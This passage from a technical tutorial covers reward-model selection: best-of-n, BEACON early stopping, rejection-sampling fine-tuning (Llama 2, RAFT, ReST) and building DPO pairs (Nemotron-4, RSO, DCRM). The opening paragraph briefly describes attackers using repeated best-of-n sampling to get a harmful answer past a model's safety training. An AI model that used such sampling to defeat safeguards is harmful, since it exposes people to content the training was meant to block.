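The limit on how far best-of-n moves a model's outputs offers less protection than it might seem to. Beirami and colleagues note that attackers use best-of-n to get past a model's safety training, by sampling repeatedly and keeping the answer that best serves their purpose. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who samples several thousand times will probably get one.

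Drawing more samples helps only as far as the selector can tell good answers from bad ones. The blog post *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a Carnegie Mellon University study of models that carry out multi-step tasks. In that study, drawing more attempts raised the best result in the set, but the models couldn't reliably pick it out.

### The cost of extra answers

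A developer with enough hardware can generate all n answers at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait n times as long. But the reward model normally scores complete answers, so the user can't start reading while the policy is still generating them.

With a fixed n, the model also generates as many answers to easy prompts as to hard ones. If its answers to a prompt are nearly identical, generating even a second one wastes compute. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding after each answer whether another is worth the compute. The method needs no training beyond that of the reward model.

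BEACON starts with three answers and assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance it must estimate. After each new answer, it updates its estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and notes the best score so far, $z$. It continues only if

$$h\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right) > \frac{c}{\sigma}.$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for generating one more answer, in units of score. The function $h$ gives the expected benefit of continuing, which BEACON looks up in a table calculated in advance. The benefit is small when the best answer already scores far above the average. When scores hardly vary, $\sigma$ is small, which makes the right-hand side large and ends the search. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the rule, so BEACON doesn't depend on comparing scores across prompts.

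Wan and colleagues tested BEACON on three mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 32 answers and a reward model of 70 billion parameters.

| Policy | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Accuracy with BEACON | Average answers used by BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

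BEACON used 51% to 84% fewer answers than best-of-32 and lost about one point of accuracy or less. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, it used 55% to 88% fewer answers and lost between 1.2 and 2.5 points of win rate. Choosing a smaller n would achieve some of this reduction, because the last few answers in a set of 32 add little. Wan and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at the same average number of answers, and BEACON still did better.

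BEACON is slow because it must see each answer's score before deciding whether to draw another. Generating answers in batches of four made it 2.3 times as fast with the LLaMA model, but raised the average number of answers from 15.8 to 17.2 and used 28% more memory. The stopping rule also relies on the reward model, so if a bad answer gets an unusually high score, BEACON may stop early and return it.

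Beirami and colleagues analyse a simpler rule, which draws answers until one scores above a fixed threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, this takes 16 draws on average. The selected answer beats a fresh one from the original model 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16, but the rule moves the policy by 2.77 nats instead of 1.83. Best-of-43 moves it about as far and wins 97.7% of the time. The threshold rule is therefore better for a developer short of computing power, and best-of-n for one who wants to stay close to the original model. Using a single threshold for all prompts also relies on comparing scores across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't support.

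A developer can reduce computation further by selecting while the answer is being written. In blockwise best-of-n, the policy generates several versions of the next stretch of text and continues from the highest-scoring one. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves similar trade-offs with an n about a tenth as large, though it requires a scorer that works on unfinished answers.

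### Use by AI laboratories

The best-documented uses of best-of-n selection are in benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using computing power equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, also helped, but the scoring model kept improving the results after majority voting had levelled off. Anthropic said this kind of parallel sampling was not available in the model it had released.

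Three months later, Anthropic used a similar method for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs. It sampled several attempts at each bug, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts. It also didn't publish results for the test filter alone, so the figures don't show how much the scoring model contributed.

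Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% without selection, averaged over repeated trials. R&D World, a trade magazine, gives a score of 82% with parallel attempts, the test filter and the scoring model. The gain of about five points is smaller than the gain of roughly seven for the two earlier models.

According to the tutorial *Reasoning & test-time compute*, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with one sample per problem, 83% by taking the consensus of 64 samples, and 93% by re-ranking 1,000 samples. By the formula, choosing among 1,000 samples moves the model's outputs by at most 5.91 nats.

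Some best-of-n systems don't use a reward model. *CodeMonkeys* had a language model write tests for its own proposed fixes, compared the fixes on those tests, and then had the model make the final choice in a separate run. This solved 57.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

There is less evidence about the use of best-of-n in products. Lambert writes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chatbots, where customers pay for extra computing power on each question. He doesn't name the companies or say how they select the answers, which could be with a reward model, an LLM judge or a majority vote.

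## How does a reward model choose answers for supervised fine-tuning?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to give high-scoring answers on the first attempt, so the developer does not have to run best-of-n on every request. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. It has no standard version, and developers settle many of the details by trial and error.

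### The procedure

1. Choose prompts. The simplest source is the set from the model's first round of supervised fine-tuning, though reusing all of them can cause overfitting.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Select the answers to keep.
5. Fine-tune the starting model on those answers, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.

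The loss in the last step is $-\sum \log \pi(y \mid x)$, summed over the selected answers. The scores don't appear in it, so an answer that scored slightly higher than the others in its group counts as much as one that scored far higher.

The name comes from a technique in statistics for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. We draw candidates from an easier distribution and accept each one with a probability that makes the accepted candidates follow the target distribution. To sample from the tilted policy, for example, we could draw answers from the reference policy and accept each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and $\beta = 1$. We would always accept the first and accept the second 37% of the time. The first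 would then make up 73% of the accepted answers, the same as its share under the tilted policy.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't calculate an acceptance probability. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer in each group, an answer that scores 1.0 is kept when the others score 0.5 but discarded when one of them scores 1.1. The training examples therefore follow the best-of-n distribution rather than the tilted policy.

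The two procedures are the same when a verifier gives each answer a score of 0 or 1 and the developer keeps every correct answer, because the acceptance probability is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. *BRiTE* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, traces many rejection-sampling fine-tuning methods to a statistical algorithm that uses rejection sampling in this way.

### Best per prompt or best overall

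A developer can keep the answer the reward model scores highest for each prompt, or pool the answers to all the prompts and keep the K with the highest scores. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers to each.

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Kept under best per prompt | Kept under top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
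| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five answers. Choosing the top five overall raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.78, but it keeps two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5. Choosing the best answer to each prompt covers every prompt, even those where all the answers are bad. For example, if the model can't yet write a correct proof, the developer will train it on its least bad incorrect proof. Choosing the top answers overall can leave such prompts out, but it can also remove a whole type of request, so the model gets no practice at it.

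Selecting overall also relies on comparing scores across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't support. Adding 1 to all four scores for prompt 5 would give its answers four of the five places. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, rank answers within each prompt for this reason, and call comparisons across prompts meaningless for a reward model of this type. Where scores are comparable, they see one advantage in ranking overall, since the developer can sample a single answer to each of many prompts and keep the best.

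### Llama 2

Meta trained five versions of the Llama 2 chat model, V1 to V5, as it collected more human comparisons and trained better reward models. Until V4, it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). For each version, it sampled answers from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model it had at the time and kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

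Meta generated answers only with its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers it selected. This can teach a small model answers that it would almost never have sampled itself, so the limit on how far best-of-n can move a model doesn't apply. Meta left the effect of this step for future work, but Dong and colleagues tested the same idea on a smaller scale. Training GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on its own selected answers raised its average score from −1.23 to 0.21, and training it on selected answers from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters raised the average to 0.74.

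Touvron and colleagues estimated how much selection could help by sampling up to 100 answers to each training prompt and comparing the maximum reward score with the median. As the number of answers grew, the maximum kept rising while the median stayed flat. They interpret the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. However, this gain is in proxy reward, so some of it may come from the reward model's errors.

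The gap also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely words more common. After Llama 2 had some preference training, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best value changed between versions, so Meta had to keep adjusting it. One possible reason is that training makes a model's answers more alike, so getting a varied set takes more randomness.

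A high temperature can be a bad choice with fewer samples. When Dong and colleagues drew eight answers from their starting model, the best one scored 3.41 on average at a temperature of 0.7, but only 2.48 at a temperature of 1.0. Drawing 32 answers at the higher temperature raised the average best score to 3.43. A higher temperature lowers the quality of a typical answer, so a developer needs more samples to benefit from the variety. The higher temperature also made the final model's answers more diverse.

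Up to V3, Meta trained each version of Llama 2 only on answers from the version just before it. The model improved overall but lost some skills, and V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta started every version from the base model, so V3 could learn to rhyme only from its training examples, and V2's selected answers may have contained too few good poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

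After V4, Meta applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before sampling from it again. Touvron and colleagues say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt, while PPO draws one answer from a model that changes at every step. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each with the largest model, or about 18 to 37 hours in total. Meta dropped PPO for Llama 3.

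Automatic graders rated the results more favorably than people did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest Llama 2 chat model beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, and its lead was larger when Meta's own reward models were the judge. Human evaluators, working with a different set of prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the rest ties.

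### RAFT and ReST

Two methods from 2023 run this procedure in a defined loop. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the developer samples K answers to each prompt in a batch and fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring ones. The developer then repeats these steps with the improved model until the average score stops rising. Dong and colleagues ran RAFT on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using batches of 2,048 prompts and a reward model that matched human preferences about 75% of the time.

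With K = 32, RAFT raised the average score from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the main PPO model. On 100 test prompts, people preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and that PPO model's answer 14 times. Against another PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, the count was 44 to 32. RAFT was also faster, taking about 7 hours compared with 8.7 for the quickest PPO run. But the comparison favours RAFT, because PPO needed so much memory that Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with it, whereas RAFT updated the whole model.

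Increasing K, the number of answers per prompt, from 8 to 32 at a temperature of 0.85 raised the final score only slightly, from 2.18 to 2.33.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) saves computation by reusing each batch of answers for several rounds of fine-tuning. In the Grow step, the model generates many answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Each of the Improve steps that follow fine-tunes the model on the answers that score above a threshold. The threshold rises each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning rate falls as the threshold rises, because the later, smaller sets of answers are easy to overfit.

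Experiments with ReST on machine translation used an existing translation metric as the reward model. On a German-to-English benchmark, supervised training gave an average score of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much training data as the first round of ReST. ReST also reduced the need for selection after training, as the best ReST model with fewer than 10 samples per sentence to choose from matched the supervised model with 200. Because one threshold applies to every sentence, hard sentences whose translations all score low drop out of the training data.

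Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) simplified ReST for mathematics and coding, where a verifier can mark each answer right or wrong. A rising threshold is unnecessary with only two possible scores, so each round has one Improve step. They also restarted from the base model in every round, as Meta did. This gave similar results on the training task to continuing from the last round's model, and much better results on other tasks. Models trained on their own correct solutions outperformed models trained on human-written ones, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds.

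### What a model learns from rejected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning looks like imitation, but its update is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. The basic reinforcement learning algorithm, Reinforce, follows the policy gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,w(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $w(y)$ is the reward. Each sampled answer becomes more likely if its weight $w$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Fine-tuning on selected answers gives the same expression, with $w = 1$ for the answers the developer keeps and $w = 0$ for the rest. Gulcehre and colleagues derive this for ReST and point out that the match is close only at the start of each round, while the model in training still resembles the one that generated the answers.

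Rejected answers have a weight of zero, so they have no effect on the update. They don't teach the model what to avoid, whether they were nearly good enough or disastrous. They become less likely only because the selected answers become more likely and the probabilities must sum to one.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives the attempts weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Reinforce, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, gives them 1, −1, −1 and −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, −0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.87, which gives 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four attempts are wrong, GRPO gives them all zero weight, while Reinforce still lowers the probability of each.

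In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much these differences matter. They trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. A verifier provided the reward. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Wrong answers affect the update | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
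|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes, if the group also has a right answer | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answers, and caps the size of the correction. It still discards wrong answers, yet it came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other. Plain RAFT was 4.0 and 2.5 points behind, so most of its gap came from something other than discarding wrong answers.

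Training on wrong answers even hurt performance in some cases. Reinforce scored 3.4 points below RAFT++ on the LLaMA model. Removing the problems where every attempt was wrong improved Reinforce markedly, while rescaling the rewards made little difference. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes largely from ignoring those problems.

Ignoring wrong answers slows learning later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. The entropy of its policy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen quickly, which left less variety among the answers available for selection. Relaxing the cap on upward corrections kept the entropy higher and improved the later results.

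These results come from two models and one subject, with rewards from a verifier. They show that selection can nearly match reinforcement learning when the selector is almost always right. A learned reward model makes more mistakes, so using one could change the result.

### Matching the best-of-n distribution directly

In principle, fine-tuning on enough best-of-n answers would teach a sufficiently flexible model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, but some of the benefit can be lost in practice. In Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiment, best-of-8 sampling from the starting model at a temperature of 1.0 had an average score of 2.48, while the model trained at the same settings reached 2.14 after all its training rounds.

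Three methods from 2024, variational best-of-n, BOND and BoNBoN, train the model towards the best-of-n distribution more directly. They rely on the formula for that distribution. If answers rarely repeat, an answer at percentile $u$ becomes $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely under best-of-n.

Variational best-of-n minimises the KL divergence of the policy from this target. Substituting the formula shows that this is equivalent to maximising

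$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This is the usual reinforcement learning objective, with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. An answer at the 99th percentile gets a reward of −0.01, a median answer −0.69 and one at the 1st percentile −4.6. The policy therefore learns to avoid bad answers, which it doesn't learn from plain fine-tuning. The reward can't exceed zero, so a very high score gets hardly more reward than an ordinary good one. But the developer has to run a reinforcement learning loop again and estimate percentiles by scoring a sample of reference answers to each prompt.

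BOND, from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted sum of two divergences. The first, which plain fine-tuning minimises, is the divergence of the target from the policy. It heavily penalises a policy for missing any answer that best-of-n would return, so a policy that can't match the target exactly may spread its probability too widely and give some poor answers. The second, used in variational best-of-n, instead penalises answers that best-of-n would rarely return.

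BOND can also approach a large n in small steps. The percentile of the best of two answers has the cumulative distribution $u^2$, and taking the best of two from that improved policy gives $u^4$. If each round matched its target exactly, four rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-16 without drawing 16 answers to one prompt.

BoNBoN keeps the plain fine-tuning loss on the best answer and adds a second loss that compares the best answer in each group with the worst. Under the best-of-n distribution, the best answer's log-probability should rise relative to the worst answer's by an average of $(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$, which is 5.5 for n = 4. BoNBoN uses this figure as its training target, so the developer doesn't have to tune the penalty strength.

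All three methods use information from low-scoring answers, which plain fine-tuning discards. If one of them worked perfectly, the fine-tuned model would match best-of-n quality while generating only one answer, but it would also reproduce every mistake the reward model makes when choosing among the n answers.

### Testing whether the reward model helps

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its performance even when no reward model selects them. The model gets more training on the prompts and may settle into a more consistent format. To find out what the reward model contributes, a developer can train a second copy of the original model on an equal number of answers chosen at random from the same set.

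Lambert provides code for this experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The code compares training on the best answer to each prompt with training on one random answer to each prompt, and training on the top K answers overall with training on K random answers from the whole pool. The test measures the accuracy of the trained models' final answers rather than the reward model's score. If the selected answers don't produce a better model than the random ones, either the reward model can't tell good answers from bad on these problems or the samples don't differ enough for the choice to matter.

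Selecting the top K overall chooses both prompts and answers, so its control tests the two choices together. To separate them, a developer could draw random answers, keeping the number per prompt the same as in the top K. In Lambert's example, that would mean two random answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5.

Gulcehre and colleagues ran a partial version of this test with ReST. When they trained on all the generated translations without filtering, the average score rose by only 1.0 point, compared with 6.9 points after four rounds of filtering. This suggests that most of the gain came from selecting data with the reward model. But the filtered model also had more rounds of training, and the same reward model both selected the data and scored the results. Human raters judged ReST's translations better than those from supervised training, which is stronger evidence that the method works,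 though it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

A proper control takes little work compared with the rest of the procedure, because the developer has already generated the answers and needs only one more fine-tuning run.

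## How does a reward model build preference pairs for DPO?

DPO uses some of the low-scoring answers that rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards, making them the rejected answers in its preference pairs. A developer who builds these pairs with a reward model has to decide which two answers to pair and how much of the score information to keep.

### The DPO loss

For one pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

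$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term measures how much more likely the chosen answer is under the policy than under the reference policy. The second term measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first term grows relative to the second.

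This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. In the formula for the ideal reinforcement learning policy, let $Z(x)$ be the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward model's loss. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from the other's. Researchers call the remaining quantity, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the policy's implicit reward.

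Before training, the policy is the same as the reference policy, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 at $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.63 at $\beta = 0.1$. To reach 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million instead of four. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference policy, as it does in PPO.

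The reward model affects training only by selecting answers and labeling each one as chosen or rejected. Its scores do not appear in the DPO loss.

### From scores to pairs

The usual method is to sample several answers to each prompt from the model to be trained, score them with the reward model, and label the highest-scoring answer chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of answers that an LLM judge prefers to those of a GPT-4 model, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The rate rose from 23.8% to 31.9% with two samples per prompt and to 45.2% with five.

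Suppose we sample eight two-sentence summaries of a letter from a model, and the reward model scores them 1.9, 2.4, 0.8, 3.1, 1.5, 2.2, −4.0 and 2.6. The usual rule pairs the highest-scoring answer, 3.1, with the lowest, −4.0. If the lowest-scoring answer broke off in the middle of a word, the pair mostly teaches the model to finish its sentences, which it already did in the other seven answers.

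A second rule keeps the same chosen answer but rejects the lowest-scoring of five answers picked at random. If those are the first five, the rejected answer scored 0.8. Perhaps it summarised the letter accurately but took three paragraphs. This pair teaches the model to follow the length instruction, which it still gets wrong. The broken answer will be among the random five 62.5% of the time when there are eight answers, so the rule often makes no difference, but only 2.5% of the time when there are 200.

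### How bad should the rejected answer be?

Xiao and colleagues found that under the usual rule for building pairs, sampling more answers eventually made the trained model worse, even though it raises the score of the best answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score. They built a dataset from each kind of pair and trained a separate policy on each. They did this for four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which made 84 policies.

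In most cases, the best pair used the answer with a reward two standard deviations above the mean as the chosen response and the one two standard deviations below it as the rejected response. This pairing gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%. The table shows a smaller repeat of the experiment on that model with 400 answers per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Win rate with the highest-scoring answer as chosen | Win rate with the answer at mean + 2 SD as chosen |
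|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | – |

The model learns little from a pair of good answers. But the lowest-scoring answer is a poor choice for the rejected one, and even an average answer works better. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 SDs below the mean, while the lowest of 400 is about 3 SDs below it. Drawing more samples therefore makes the lowest-scoring answer more unusual as well as worse.

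Xiao and colleagues think the policy overfits to these outliers. Policies trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers reached the lowest training loss but did worse on the benchmark. This fits the example of the broken summary, where the two answers are easy to tell apart but the policy learns little from them. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They claim that a large gap between the reward model's scores flattens the DPO loss, but those scores don't appear in the loss.

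They recommend the second rule in the summary example for practical use. The lowest of five is meant to approximate the answer two SDs below the mean when there are too few samples to locate that point. With eight scores, the closest to that point is always the lowest one. The lowest of five is usually closer to one SD below the mean, but the table suggests that this matters little. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

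The improvement from choosing better pairs may be smaller than it looks, because two attempts at the baseline differed by about as much. Using the usual rule and only five samples, Xiao and colleagues got a win rate of 45.2%, while the SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO, had reported 48.2% for the same Llama model.

### Which differences should a pair contain?

Two answers can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or the use of emojis. DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen answer relative to the whole rejected one, so the policy can learn these differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the difference in a pair is useful:

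$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

The numerator grows with the gap between the two reward model scores. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair with a score gap of 0.8, $e = 120$ and $p = 15$ has twice the DCRM of a pair with a larger gap of 1.0, $e = 300$ and $p = 30$.

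Huang and Goyal trained three small models with DPO on several kinds of pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters.

| Source of the two answers | How the chosen answer was decided | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 14.2% |
| Both from the model itself | Reward model | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 24.6% |
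| Both from Mistral-7B | Reward model | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 20.0% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma, the stronger model | 10.3% |

The comparison favours single-source pairs, because the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers for them but had only one answer from each model for the mixed pairs. The last two rows are a fairer test, since they use the same answers and differ only in the labels. The reward model ranked Gemma's answer higher about 70% of the time. Labelling Gemma's answer as better in the other 30% too made the trained model worse than the one Huang and Goyal started with. Gemma's answers also contained more emojis, and the trained model picked up such stylistic habits.

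Across many datasets, average DCRM correlated with the improvement in win rate at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Huang and Goyal then calculated DCRM for every possible pair of existing answers and kept the pairs with the highest values. For the Llama 3.2 model's own answers, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. For a Llama 2 model it made almost no difference, perhaps because that model's answers were already similar. When Huang and Goyal removed the score gap from the formula for the Llama 2 model and chose the most similar answers, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, so similarity helps only if the reward model also detects a real difference in quality.

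### Sampling pairs closer to the optimal policy

The recipes above draw their answers from the model before training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that the answers should come from the optimal policy, which training is meant to reach. DPO estimates that policy from preferences, and statistically, the best data for estimating a distribution are samples from it.

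Their method, RSO, uses a reward model to approximate such samples. It applies the statistical form of rejection sampling described earlier, with acceptance probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$, so an answer that scores one point below the best remaining candidate has a 14% chance of acceptance, and an answer two points below has a 2% chance. They drew 64 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters, kept 8 by rejection sampling, and used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of them.

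Liu and colleagues describe $\beta$ here as a measure of trust in the reward model. When $\beta$ is very small, RSO keeps only the top-scoring answers, and when it is very large, RSO keeps answers at random. They recommend a small $\beta$ only if the reward model is accurate and robust, and in practice they choose the value by testing. They report that on summarisation and dialogue, RSO beat both ordinary DPO and an earlier method that samples pairs from the starting model, in evaluations by a gold reward model, LLM judges and people.

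This is hard to reconcile with Xiao's results, in which training on pairs of two good answers worked poorly, because RSO tends to remove the poor answers that Xiao would label rejected. One possible explanation is that RSO's acceptance rule is random, so the 8 surviving answers still vary in quality, while Xiao's worst-performing pairs were chosen to have a small score gap. The experiments also used models of very different sizes and different training data.

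### Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia used a reward model to build preference pairs on a large scale. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuning and preference data were more than 98% synthetic. The company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for training the reward model and preference tuning.

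Nvidia made its reward model by replacing the last layer of its base model with one that predicts five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings. Nvidia found that this method separated helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as length, better than Bradley-Terry models, which are trained on comparisons. Unlike comparisons, ratings also put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

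For most prompts, Nvidia collected answers from several intermediate versions of its models. It made harder pairs by sampling repeatedly from the best version. Where a prompt had a known answer, or a program could check whether the instruction was followed, Nvidia chose a correct answer and rejected an incorrect one. For all other prompts, it needed a judge to choose between the answers.

Nvidia first used an LLM judge. It showed the judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed. It later compared this judge with its reward model on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark described above. In the Chat-Hard category, where the better of two answers is hard to identify, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nvidia considered this category especially important for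 ranking synthetic answers, and switched to the reward model for later datasets.

The gap is weak evidence about LLM judges in general. Nvidia doesn't name the judge that scored 54%, and three GPT-4 models in the same report scored between 70% and 75% on Chat-Hard. All these models date from 2024.

Like Meta, Nvidia added an imitation loss to DPO to keep the model likely to produce the chosen answers. This loss also trains the model to copy the chosen answer even when it is bad and the rejected one is just worse. Nvidia therefore kept only pairs whose chosen answer the reward model scored highly, which left 160,000 examples.

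### Restoring the margin

A reward model's label for a pair records only which response scored higher, not by how much. A pair scoring 3.1 and 3.0 gets the same label as one scoring 3.1 and −4.0, and DPO pushes the likelihoods of the two responses as far apart as it can in both cases. For the first pair, that means making a good response much less likely because it scored slightly lower than the other.

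Nvidia's remedy, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), trains the policy to match the size of the gap. Let $g$ be the gap between the two reward model scores and $\Delta$ the gap between the two implicit rewards, which is the quantity inside the brackets of the DPO loss. With Nvidia's settings, the main loss is

$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(\Delta)} + \big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(\Delta)}.$$

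This is the KL divergence between two predictions of which answer people will prefer, one based on the reward model and one on the policy. It is zero when $\Delta = g$. For the pair scoring 3.1 and 3.0, training widens the policy's gap until it reaches 0.1, and narrows it if it grows beyond that.

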